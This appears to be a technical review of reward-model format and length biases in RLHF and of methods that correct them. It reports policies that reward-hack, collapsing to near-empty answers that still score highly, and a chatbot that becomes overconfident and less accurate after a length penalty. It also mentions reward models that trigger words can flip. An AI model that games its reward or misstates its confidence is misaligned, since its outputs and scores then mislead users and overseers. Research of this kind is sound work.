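After 180 training steps, the reward had reached its maximum and the median response to held-out prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18. Some responses consisted of little more than the tokens the constraints required, and later ones included empty headings and a single phrase repeated many times. At that point, 38% of the responses scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words.

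The usual benchmarks did not reveal the problem because they also don't measure whether a response does the task. After 180 steps, scores had risen from 71.2% to 76.4% on IFEval and from 27.0% to 43.0% on IFBench. On AdvancedIF, where a judge model applies criteria written by experts, the score fell from 39.2% to 37.4%.

The researchers' alternative, LIFT-Train, also rewards the content of the response. Each task asks for a document on a given topic, and a judge model checks whether it covers the required points. When trained on these tasks, the same chatbot kept writing responses of about 400 to 500 words, and no high-scoring response had fewer than 30 words. The topics and prompts also differed from IFTrain's, so the content requirements may not be the only reason. But a version with prompts styled like IFTrain's also avoided the collapse, so prompt style is a less likely explanation.

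Even without the collapse, training on LIFT-Train raised the chatbot's scores on three other instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval, IFBench and AdvancedIF, by only about 1 point each. Its score on the researchers' own benchmark rose from 42.3% to 82.2%, but the same judge model supplied both the training reward and part of that score.

That judge is also lenient. People marked 78 of 305 sampled responses as failing a requirement. The judge accepted 45 of those 78 even when given only the relevant passage, and 68 when given the whole document. A chatbot could therefore learn to satisfy the judge without meeting the requirement, and longer training might lead to this.

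Responses can become shorter without reward hacking. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, reports that responses also became shorter when rubrics covered only what a response must contain. Padding added no reward and sometimes broke a constraint, so the policy learned to omit it. The score on AdvancedIF rose by 17.4 points, to 62.9%, so the model seems to have removed padding rather than the answer.

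### Which stage of training is responsible?

When a model fails to drop bullets on request, the cause may be RLHF, the supervised examples, the pretraining text, or the difficulty of the request. *ReFormBench* and *ComplexIF* test finished models, most of which have been through all three training stages, so their results can't separate these causes.

To separate these explanations, researchers could take an open model and save a copy after each stage of training. They would record each copy's default format and measure how often it meets constraints that go against that default and constraints that don't. If RLHF is responsible, the difference between the two rates should grow during RLHF, particularly for formats that the reward model favours. If the supervised examples are responsible, the difference should already exist before RLHF begins. Difficulty alone would affect compliance in much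 the same way whether or not the reward model favoured the format.

The experiment would also need a second RLHF run from the same starting point, with a reward model that has no preference for the format. Without it, any change could come from RLHF in general. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) uses a similar design to study whether models can still adopt different perspectives after training. Its 36 RLHF runs are divided into groups of six, and the runs within each group use the same questions and prompts and differ only in the reward model. Applying this design to lists or bold text would directly test whether the reward makes models keep a format when asked to drop it.

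Existing comparisons between training stages give only indirect evidence. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how widely a model spreads its probability over possible continuations of a story. Supervised fine-tuning narrowed this spread the most. DPO then reduced it from 2.35 to 2.17, and PPO reduced it from 2.35 to 2.19, while iterative DPO preserved some of the variety. If formatting follows the same pattern, much of a model's default format could be in place before any reward model is used. But a narrow default is not necessarily hard to change, and the study tested stories rather than requests for a format.

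*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* provides some evidence that preference training does no lasting damage. The paper applies reinforcement learning with program checks to two versions of the same model, one trained only with supervised fine-tuning and one also trained with DPO. The DPO version ended up better at following precise instructions, so any formatting habits it had picked up from DPO did not stop it from learning to meet constraints later. However, the test did not single out constraints that went against those habits.

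## Can a reward model be trained not to reward format?

Developers can try to remove a format bias while training the reward model, by changing the comparisons it learns from or the loss it minimises. Several methods bring the preference for bold text or lists close to zero on matched pairs. Most tests only check whether the preference is gone, so it is less clear whether the corrected models still reward lists where lists help.

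### Deleting the formatted examples

The simplest remedy is to delete every comparison in which a response contains the format. Zhang and colleagues did this for bold text and lists, which removed 57% of their training pairs. They then measured the reward model's general ability on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known. They excluded the RewardBench pairs in which only one response used bold text or a list, so that a format preference could not affect the scores.

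The table compares deletion with a method that uses two reward heads, which is explained below. The first two columns of numbers show the percentage of matched pairs in which the reward model favoured the formatted version, and the others show its percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training method | Bold favoured | List favoured | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
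| No correction | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Two heads, for bold | 56.0 | Not reported | 84.2 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| Two heads, for bold, with reordered batches | 54.5 | Not reported | 98.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| Two heads, for bold and lists, with reordered batches | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

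Deletion removed both preferences, but accuracy on hard chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%, and the other three scores fell by 4 to 8 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute these drops to the smaller dataset. But deletion probably also removed most of the examples for some kinds of prompt, since answers to requests for instructions often contain lists. Deleting the same number of pairs at random would test whether the smaller dataset explains the drops.

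Deletion also removes the evidence about lists without teaching a reward model that they are irrelevant, so a preference from the base model or from related features can remain. Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot with a similarly filtered reward model, and it still used more formatting than before.

### Two reward heads, one of which developers discard

A second approach keeps all the data and splits the reward into two parts. It comes from ODIN, a method Lichang Chen and colleagues published in 2024 to remove length bias. Wang, Shi and colleagues describe ODIN as adding two output layers, or heads, to the same language model. One learns a reward that follows length, and the other learns a reward for quality.

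Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to bold text and lists. Call the quality head r_A and the format head r_D. The sum of the two has to explain the annotators' choices, through the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

L_R = −log σ(r_A(x, y_w) + r_D(x, y_w) − r_A(x, y_l) − r_D(x, y_l)).

A second loss determines which head learns about format. Let n be the number of bold words or list items in a response, and ρ the correlation across the responses in a batch. Then

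L_C = |ρ(r_A, n)| − ρ(r_D, n).

This loss is lowest when the quality head's scores are uncorrelated with the amount of formatting and the format head's scores have a correlation of 1 with it. The full objective adds λ · L_C once for the preferred responses and once for the rejected ones, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

The second head lets the model fit the data without putting the format bonus into the quality score. If lists win 62 of 100 comparisons between equally good answers, the total reward has to be about 0.5 higher for the list. A single head that gave lists no bonus would misfit those comparisons. With two heads, r_D can supply the 0.5 while r_A scores both answers the same. After training, developers discard r_D and use r_A as the reward.

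The reward used for evaluation was almost certainly r_A, although one sentence in the paper names r_D. The loss trains r_D to follow the amount of formatting as closely as possible, so using it as the reward would strengthen the preference for bold text. The reported preference instead fell from 89.0% to 54.5%, which is consistent with using r_A.

### Why rare formats are harder to remove

Every response has a length, but fewer than 2% of the responses in the training data contained bold text. If the share is 1%, about 28% of batches of 128 responses have no bold text, so the correlation between reward and bold text is undefined. Another 36% have exactly one response with bold text. There, the correlation depends on whether that response scores above or below the average, so the loss pushes its reward towards the average even if the response is unusually good or bad.

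The results fit this explanation. Without any change to the batches, the two-head method reduced the preference for bold text to 56.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 98.3% to 84.2%, a larger drop than deletion caused. For lists, which were about 20 times as common as bold text, accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at 98.4% with the same method and the same λ of 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by reordering the data. They grouped the pairs that contained the format, so that the correlation in those batches was calculated from many examples, and skipped L_C in batches with no such pairs. With this change, the reward model favoured bold text in 54.5% of pairs and did about as well as the uncorrected model on RewardBench, or slightly better. Without reordering, doubling λ to 0.2 reduced the preference only a little further, to 53.5%, and lowered accuracy by another 2 to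 5 points in each category.

If better answers really contain more lists, because lists suit many requests, a quality head whose scores don't correlate with lists must undervalue some good answers. The RewardBench scores wouldn't show these errors, because Zhang and colleagues had removed the comparisons between a helpful list and a less helpful paragraph, where the errors would appear.

### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

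Bharadwaj and colleagues aimed for agreement with people instead. They used counterfactual data augmentation, which means adding artificial examples that differ from real ones in a chosen feature. To correct a preference for lists, they

1. labelled the responses in the Skywork training data according to whether they contained a list
2. selected pairs in which neither response did
3. had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response with more structure
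4. added the new pair to the data, with the original preferred response still marked as better.

They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each of their five features. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the artificial pairs from shifting the data too far. They then trained existing reward models further on this data.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. Their RewardBench scores hardly changed. The table shows the change for each feature in percentage points.

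| Feature | Change in how often the model favoured it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

All of the average improvement came from vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, disagreement rose by an average of 1.7 points, though none of those changes was clearly different from zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, so the method removed part of a preference that people shared.

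The new pairs risk overcorrection because the added feature always loses, so nothing in them stops the reward model from going past neutrality and penalising it. Lists won 62 of the 100 comparisons between equally good answers. Adding 100 comparisons in which a list loses to an equally good answer brings that to 62 of 200, and the best-fitting bonus drops from about +0.5 to −0.8.

The real pairs push less hard than this because the rejected response was usually already worse. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher on quality, a list bonus of 0.5 for the rejected response narrows the gap to 1.5. The Bradley–Terry loss then pushes against the bonus with strength 1 − σ(1.5), or 0.18, compared with 1 − σ(−0.5), or 0.62, in a matched pair of equal quality. GPT-4o also wrote every new rejected response, so the reward model could lower its loss partly by penalising GPT-4o's wording instead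 of the list.

The prompt for labelling lists also asked whether the user's query explicitly or implicitly requested a list, but Bharadwaj and colleagues selected pairs only by the format of the responses. If they had also excluded queries that requested a list, the new pairs would have penalised lists only where the user had not requested one.

Correcting several features at once worked about as well. A reward model trained on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness favoured the longer answer in 45.2% of pairs, down from 60.1%, while people favoured it in 33.7%. The model's RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

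### Prompt Bias Calibration

Wang, Shi and colleagues designed their correction for prompt-template bias, in which a reward model gives a kind of document extra points under prompts that didn't ask for it. Their method, Prompt Bias Calibration (PBC), adds a head that predicts the average reward for a prompt. The head reads the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. For each comparison, training adds the term

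L_c = (r(x, y_w) − C(x))² + (r(x, y_l) − C(x))²,

where C(x) is the predicted average, and multiplies it by a weight η, which was 0.05 in the main experiments. During RLHF, the policy receives r(x, y) − C(x) as its reward.

The language model processes text from left to right, so its state at the end of the prompt can't depend on the response. The offset that Wang, Shi and colleagues subtract therefore depends on the prompt alone, although they write it as a function of the prompt and the typical response. Subtracting it cannot reorder the responses to a prompt or change which policy is best. It can make PPO less noisy, but any correction of a format preference has to come from the effect of L_c on r.

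Writing m for the average of the two rewards shows what that effect is:

L_c = ½(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))² + 2(m − C(x))².

The first part penalises any gap in reward between the two responses, whatever caused it, so it shrinks gaps due to quality as well as those due to format. In the example where lists win 62 of 100 comparisons, it lowers the best-fitting bonus from 0.49 to about 0.41. With β at 0.1, that bonus would still multiply the odds of a list by about 60.

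The second part rewards the model for keeping each pair's average close to a value it can predict from the prompt. This doesn't rule out prompt-template bias, because the head can predict a high average for requests for papers whether the reward model gives the extra points for the request or the paper.

PBC might still help indirectly. Wang, Shi and colleagues argue that estimating the average early in the text lets the model concentrate on differences between responses. A network that has already computed the offset from the prompt may be less likely to compute it again from the response. The loss doesn't require this, so only experiments can show whether it happens.

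In their published rankings of differently formatted responses, PBC improved one ranking and worsened another. For the advertising phrase, the PBC model placed the requested advertisement 1.57 points ahead of the tech article, which the ordinary reward model had ranked first. For the journal entry about stargazing, PBC moved the tech article up from last place to third, above a personal reflection on the stars. These are single examples, and a different random seed might change the rankings.

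### Combining the offset with a length correction

Wang, Shi and colleagues also combined PBC with the two-head method. In this version, called LPBC, the reward is the sum of a quality part r_Q and a length part r_L, each with its own predicted offset. The loss for length becomes

L_l = ρ(r_Q − C_Q, length) − ρ(r_L − C_L, length).

Subtracting each prompt's average reward first can matter, because a reward model can otherwise prefer longer answers without its rewards correlating with length. Suppose two answers to a recipe request have 400 and 300 words, two answers to a factual question have 200 and 100 words, and every 100 words earn 1 point. The rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the model lowers both recipe rewards by 2.5, they become 1.5 and 0.5, and the correlation with length across the four answers is exactly zero, even though the longer answer to each prompt still gets the higher reward.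 After the subtraction, the correlation is 0.45, so the loss can detect the preference.

As printed, the formula has no absolute value around the first correlation, so minimising it would push the quality head towards favouring short responses rather than ignoring length. In the advertising example, PBC and LPBC both moved a short poem from fifth place to third. Wang, Shi and colleagues see the LPBC result as a sign of reduced length bias, but PBC achieved the same ranking for the poem without correcting for length.

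The table gives results for reward models and for the Llama-2-7b chatbots trained on them. The first three columns of numbers give the chatbots' scores on reading comprehension, general knowledge and conversation (out of 10), and the last two give the reward models' test results.

| Method | DROP | MMLU | MT-Bench | RewardBench chat | RewardBench hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 29.5 | 43.8 | 3.09 | 89.7 | 41.9 |
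| ODIN | 29.8 | 42.3 | 3.12 | 85.2 | 37.9 |
| PBC | 31.6 | 43.8 | 2.98 | 74.0 | 34.4 |
| ODIN and PBC | 32.0 | 45.6 | 3.21 | 89.1 | 40.4 |
| LPBC | 31.6 | 45.9 | 3.67 | 88.2 | 45.4 |

PBC alone improved reading comprehension by 2 points, but it made the reward model much worse at judging chat and slightly lowered the chatbot's MT-Bench score. LPBC had the best MT-Bench score and kept most of the reward model's accuracy on chat. With or without a correction, all of these reward models did worse than random guessing on the hard comparisons.

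Wang, Shi and colleagues designed their method for responses whose theme matches the prompt but whose format doesn't, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove it ranks these responses correctly. They also found that larger values of η made the reward model less accurate on its own validation data.

### Methods that find the bias themselves

Two-head training and counterfactual pairs require developers to name the feature in advance. Several methods from 2026 are designed to remove that requirement by separating quality from superficial features inside the reward model.

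Yang and colleagues split the model's internal representation of a response into a causal part, which should contain what makes the response better, and a non-causal part for everything else. The reward is computed only from the causal part. A bottleneck limits how much information the causal part can hold, and a decoder is used to check that the two parts together still describe the response. A separate head is trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail.

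They tested the method, CausalRM, on a fixed opening phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", similar to the affirmative openings that GPT-4 Turbo favoured in Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs. In the training data, they put the phrase before 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, 30% of each kind began with it. The table shows accuracy on conversations from the same source as the training data.

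| Reward model | Trained on clean data | Trained with the phrase added | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% | −11.4 |
| InfoRM, with a bottleneck only | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | −1.7 |

CausalRM was least affected by the phrase, but its loss doesn't fully explain why. The phrase predicted which response annotators had preferred, so the loss favors encoding it in the causal part. Training also removes anything that predicts the preference from the non-causal part, so it would remove the phrase from there, even though that part is meant to hold superficial features. The bottleneck is a more likely cause of the robustness, since InfoRM also has one and lost only 4 points.

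In a separate test on mathematics, CausalRM's average reward barely changed with the length of a solution, while the other models gave longer solutions lower scores. Chatbots trained with CausalRM answered 74.0% of the problems in the original benchmarks correctly, compared with 67.8% for those trained with the standard reward model and 72.5% for those trained with GoalRM, an earlier method.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, use sparsity instead. Their model, BNRM, describes each response by a list of non-negative factors θ, most of them close to zero. The reward is the weighted sum θᵀΦ, where the weights Φ are the same for all responses and also mostly close to zero. The model learns a probability distribution for each factor and weight instead of a single value, and training penalises distributions that stray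 from a prior assumption that most values are close to zero. This is meant to give misleading factors a weight near zero.

On the hard comparisons of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the richer style, the correlation between reward and length was 0.488 for a standard reward model and 0.123 for BNRM. BNRM was also more accurate overall, but it was no less dependent on style by RM-Bench's measure, which is the difference in accuracy between easy and hard comparisons. The standard model was right in 76.4% of the easy comparisons and 33.6% of the hard ones, a difference of about 43 points. BNRM was right in 82.9% of the easy ones and, judging from its overall average, about 36% of the hard ones, a difference of about 47 points.

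CausalRM and BNRM use the same preference labels as an ordinary reward model to learn which information to keep. If lists win 62% of comparisons, a factor for lists helps predict the labels, and the labels provide no direct evidence that it should be ignored. Limiting the amount of information can remove weak cues, but a strong, simple cue such as a list may remain because it takes little information to record.

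Lu and colleagues do bring in outside information, by measuring how well a response allows a decoder to reconstruct the prompt. With s as the reconstruction error, their method, CARP, trains the reward model on the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) + k(s_w − s_l)).

When the preferred response reconstructs the prompt better, s_w − s_l is negative, and the reward gap must be larger to reach the same loss. The trained reward therefore behaves roughly like an ordinary reward minus k times the error. A 9-billion-parameter model improved from 83.2% to 86.8% on RewardBench. It also became nearly neutral about length, scoring the longer of two rewrites higher in 48.0% of cases instead of 24.6%.

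CARP did worse than the ordinary model on safety (88.2% against 89.7%) and on ordinary chat (94.7% against 96.4%). Lu and colleagues attribute the lower safety score to refusals, which are good answers to harmful requests but have high reconstruction error because they depart from what the prompt asks for. They switched off the extra term for about 7% of the training pairs, where the preferred response had a much higher error, but this only partly solved the problem.

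### Teaching indifference with ties

Ties are another source of outside information. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ only in a superficial feature, and training treats each of them as the winner half the time. If m is the reward gap between the two, the loss is

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest when m is zero. Ties therefore pull a preference towards neutrality but never past it. Adding 100 ties to the 100 comparisons in which lists won 62 times gives lists 112 wins out of 200, and the bonus falls from about 0.5 to 0.24. The same number of pairs in which lists always lose would have brought it to −0.8.

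Training on ties takes extra computation, and many ties have little effect. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study how to choose the most useful ones. They first train the reward model on the ordinary comparisons, then keep the ties with the largest score gaps in either direction. The training signal from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the model's scores for the two responses, so a tie between responses that the model already scores equally changes nothing. Under simplifying assumptions about how the ties vary, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), which makes it about 12 times as large for a gap of 2 as for a gap of 0.5.

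In one experiment, they trained a small Llama chatbot on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, using DPO, which involves no separate reward model. They always labelled the safe answer as preferred, and usually gave it more emojis than the unsafe one in the training data but fewer in the test data. With 500 selected ties, the chatbot's implicit reward favoured the safe answer in 68.4% of test pairs, compared with 59.3% for 500 ties chosen at random. In a second task, about recommending hotels, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%.

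Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties from natural data. Removing emojis or bold text from a response is easy and rarely changes its quality, but a list and a paragraph with the same content are a true tie only for prompts where both formats serve the reader equally well. Constructing ties of this kind therefore requires someone to decide which prompts qualify.

### Do the corrections help when a user requests a format?

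A reward model that ignored format completely could not train a language model to follow format requests. If a user bans bullets, a bulleted answer should score lower than the same answer in prose. If the two scored equally, the language model would have no incentive to follow the ban. The reward model therefore needs training comparisons in which the better format depends on the prompt.

CARP could help in some of these cases. It is easy to infer from an advertisement that the prompt asked for one, so a paper written instead should have a higher reconstruction error. A ban on bullets is harder to infer from a response, because a plain paragraph could answer almost any prompt. Lu and colleagues tested their reward model on length and on answers that drift from the topic, so their results don't show whether CARP would help in either case.

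BNRM comes closest to having been tested on format requests, because Duan and colleagues used it to train chatbots with PPO and then measured their IFEval scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 72.8% to 78.2%, while five other reward methods left it between 65.5% and 74.1%. A second chatbot, trained only with supervised fine-tuning before PPO, improved from 44.9% to 52.4%. But IFEval covers much more than layout, and Duan and colleagues don't report a separate score for layout, so the improvement may have little to do with lists or bold text.

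## Can a finished reward model be corrected without retraining?

Developers often use a reward model that someone else trained, and they may not have its training data. They can still correct it by adjusting the scores it returns or by changing a small part of the network. These corrections take little compute and can remove most of a preference for length, but they can also reverse it or remove a preference for formatting that helps readers.

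### Adjusting the score

The simplest correction is a fixed length penalty, which replaces the reward r(x, y) with r(x, y) − α|y|, where |y| is the number of characters in the response. A common choice for α is 0.001, so every 1,000 characters lower the reward by one point.

The effect of a one-point penalty depends on the reward model's scale. Fein and colleagues found that on RewardBench 2, Skywork-Qwen-8B scored preferred responses an average of 10.7 points above rejected ones, while AllenAI-Llama-8B scored them only 2.8 points above. A fixed length penalty is also designed for reward models that favour long responses, but several newer models penalise padding.

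Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the correction from the reward model's own scores. They assume that a reward is the sum of the response's true quality and a bias that depends only on its length. For each response, their method fits a line to the rewards of responses with similar lengths, giving the closest lengths the most weight. It then subtracts the fitted value, which is the typical reward for that length. Suppose responses of about 300 words typically score 1.0 and those of about 600 words typically score 2.2. A 600-word response that scored 2.5 drops to 0.3, while a 300-word response that scored 1.5 drops to 0.5 and now ranks higher.

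This local regression takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 responses on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02. Combined with a length penalty, it raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points. When Huang and colleagues applied the regression to Markdown features such as lists instead of length, accuracy rose by 1.9 points.

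The method assumes that long and short responses are equally good on average. If longer responses are better, the typical reward for their length partly reflects their quality, so subtracting it also removes some deserved reward.

### From favouring style to penalising it

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested both corrections on RM-Bench in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. The correct answer has the richer style in the benchmark's easy comparisons, and the wrong answer has it in the hard ones. They used FsfairX and GRM, a smaller open reward model based on Gemma 2. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

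| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | Local regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM | Local regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

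The regression brought GRM close to equal accuracy on easy and hard comparisons, but it left FsfairX 20 points more accurate on the hard ones than on the easy ones. FsfairX went from favouring the richer style to penalising it, and the change did not show in its average accuracy.

Subtracting a fitted length trend from a reward model's scores can introduce errors when the regression combines responses to different prompts. Suppose two answers to a factual question have 100 and 200 words and both score 1, while two travel plans have 500 and 600 words and both score 5. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.94 for every 100 words because the travel plans are both longer and higher-scoring. Subtracting this line removes a length bias that doesn't exist and puts the longer answer to each prompt 0.94 points behind the shorter one.

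Fein and colleagues found a similar problem when five reward models each scored 64 responses per prompt. Local regression reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts combined. Among responses to the same prompt, however, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter responses. Best-of-n sampling and RLHF choose between responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within a prompt matters more for them.

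### Removing a direction from the network

Fein and colleagues' own correction changes the reward model's internal state instead of its score. Just before the final layer computes the reward, the network represents the prompt and response as a list of numbers, h. The researchers average h over responses that have a feature and over responses that lack it, and take the difference between the averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p, and the correction removes the part of h that lies along it:

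h_new = h − α(p · h)p.

With α at 1, nothing remains along p. This operation is called null-space projection.

Suppose h has only two numbers, and averages (5, 5) for verbose solutions and (2, 1) for concise ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so p is (0.6, 0.8). The projection moves both averages to the same point, (0.8, −0.6). If the reward is the first number plus half the second, verbose solutions originally scored 7.5 on average and concise ones 2.5. After the projection, both average 0.5.

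The projection can also weaken useful signals. Suppose a correct answer raises the first number by 1, which originally earned 1 extra point. After the projection, that change earns only 0.4 because part of it lay along p. A signal at right angles to p would keep its full effect, and one entirely along p would disappear.

Fein and colleagues found the direction for length using verbose and concise mathematics solutions like those in their length test. The projection raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy with verbose correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and left its accuracy with concise ones almost unchanged. It also worked against the opposite bias in DeBERTa, the older model that favoured long text. Removing a direction removes either a bonus or a penalty, so developers don't need to know in advance which one the reward model has.

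The method also worked for expressions of uncertainty. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Afterwards, adding the phrase changed accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. The results were mixed for position bias, a preference for answers listed in a particular place. The projection clearly reduced this bias in some models but did not eliminate it.

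Sycophancy was harder to remove, because the projection weakened agreement with the user in general, including when the user was right. In one set of questions that Skywork-Qwen-8B could answer correctly without a hint, the projection cut how often the model favoured a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had got wrong, it also cut how often the model favoured a correct suggestion, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

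Fein and colleagues also class the preference for a particular model's writing style as resistant to this method. Their evidence is weaker here because they measured how well a simple classifier could detect the style in h, not the rewards after a correction. Removing one direction brought the classifier close to chance for four of the five reward models, much as it did for length.

For best-of-64 sampling, they estimated a new length direction from the longest and shortest responses to a separate set of AlpacaEval prompts. The projection reduced the average strength of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. With four of the five reward models, the responses chosen by the corrected model beat those chosen by the uncorrected one in more than half of length-controlled comparisons. With the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, they won 46.2%.

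On mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. Accuracy with the other four reward models changed by at most 0.2 points. The projection therefore did little harm to the newer models but did not help them select correct solutions more often.

### Holding neurons at their median

CIRM, a method by Shinoda and colleagues, changes individual neurons throughout the network. It covers five features: length, the number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. The researchers measured how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with each feature on 500 examples from RewardBench. They then fixed the activations of the most strongly correlated neurons at their median values, so that they no longer vary between responses. This changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX, mostly in the early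 layers.

To test the effect on chatbots, they used the corrected reward models to label pairs for DPO. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates in per cent.

| Chatbot and reward model | Win rate, no correction | Win rate, CIRM | Length-controlled, no correction | Length-controlled, CIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 47.5 | 50.1 | 37.5 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 49.7 | 51.2 | 37.8 | 39.5 |
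| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 57.2 | 56.6 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 58.6 | 60.5 | 55.3 | 57.8 |

The length penalty and local regression also raised the length-controlled win rate in all four settings, usually by more than CIRM did, but they usually lowered the ordinary win rate. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that CIRM avoids this trade-off, but results on RM-Bench suggest that it does not remove the bias. On the benchmark's hard comparisons, CIRM raised GRM's accuracy only from 45.7% to 47.6% and lowered FsfairX's from 49.8% to 49.0%. Both models remained almost 40 points more accurate on the easy comparisons.

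CIRM hardly affected bold text either. When two responses differed in bold text, GRM's labels favoured the one with more of it in 65.3% of pairs before the correction and 65.0% after. For FsfairX, the share rose from 67.1% to 68.3%. Gemma chatbots trained with CIRM also used almost as many bold markers as those trained without it. Less bold text therefore cannot explain most of the increase in win rates, and AlpacaEval's judge itself favours bold text.

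It is unclear why the correction was so weak. Other neurons may carry the same information, so the network can still detect bold text after CIRM fixes a few of them. The researchers also chose the number of neurons by accuracy on RewardBench, which favours small changes if formatted answers in that benchmark are often better.

### Choosing corrections for each dataset

If the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, removing the direction p from the weights has the same effect on the reward as removing it from h for every response, so developers can change the weights instead. *HARVE* (2026) uses this approach to remove several directions associated with reward hacking at once, with adjustable strength.

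*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) also edits the weights, but with different corrections for each dataset. The method first trains a sparse autoencoder whose features correspond to named attributes such as length, formatting, confidence and emoji use. For each attribute, it then finds a direction in which to change the weights, and makes the change as large as possible without lowering accuracy on ordinary comparisons by more than a fixed amount.

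For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes in two ways, by how strongly the reward varies with each one and by how much correcting for it would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and applies the corrections with the lowest totals. This step needs responses and their rewards but no human preference data. The table shows average accuracy for five reward models when BiasReducer could combine several corrections.

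| Benchmark | Original | BiasReducer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5% | 60.8% | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% | 6.9 |

When BiasReducer chose a single correction for each dataset, it gained 15.7 points on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.0 on JudgeBiasBench, compared with 10.1 and 1.0 from always using the correction that had worked best on the original data. On RM-Bench, the fixed correction did slightly better, gaining 6.6 points against 6.2.

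The gain on hard comparisons doesn't by itself show whether the reward models became neutral about style or began to penalise it, as FsfairX did after local regression.

Training a small Qwen model with the original reward model increased its average response from 274 to 331 words, while training with the corrected one increased it only to 285. Both runs used GRPO, a method related to PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, also rated answers from the model trained with the corrected reward model higher, at 4.53 out of 10 compared with 4.29. The correction made a small Llama model less verbose too, with almost no change in rated quality.

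BiasReducer selects attributes that influence the reward, whether or not that influence is a mistake. For example, if the reward model correctly favours lists in a dataset of requests for instructions, BiasReducer could still select formatting for removal.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to correct a different kind of error, in which reward models reverse their preference after a paraphrase, an added phrase such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users", or a hidden trigger word. One of its two methods finds the features that become more active after such changes and suppresses them equally in every response. The other learns an adjustment that can vary between responses. The paper reports that both substantially reduce wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and hallucination, but these results don't concern lists or bold text.

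### When a correction causes another problem

A correction can also lead a chatbot to exploit a different feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama chatbot using GRPO and the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, with length penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens. The heaviest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. But the chatbot's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%.

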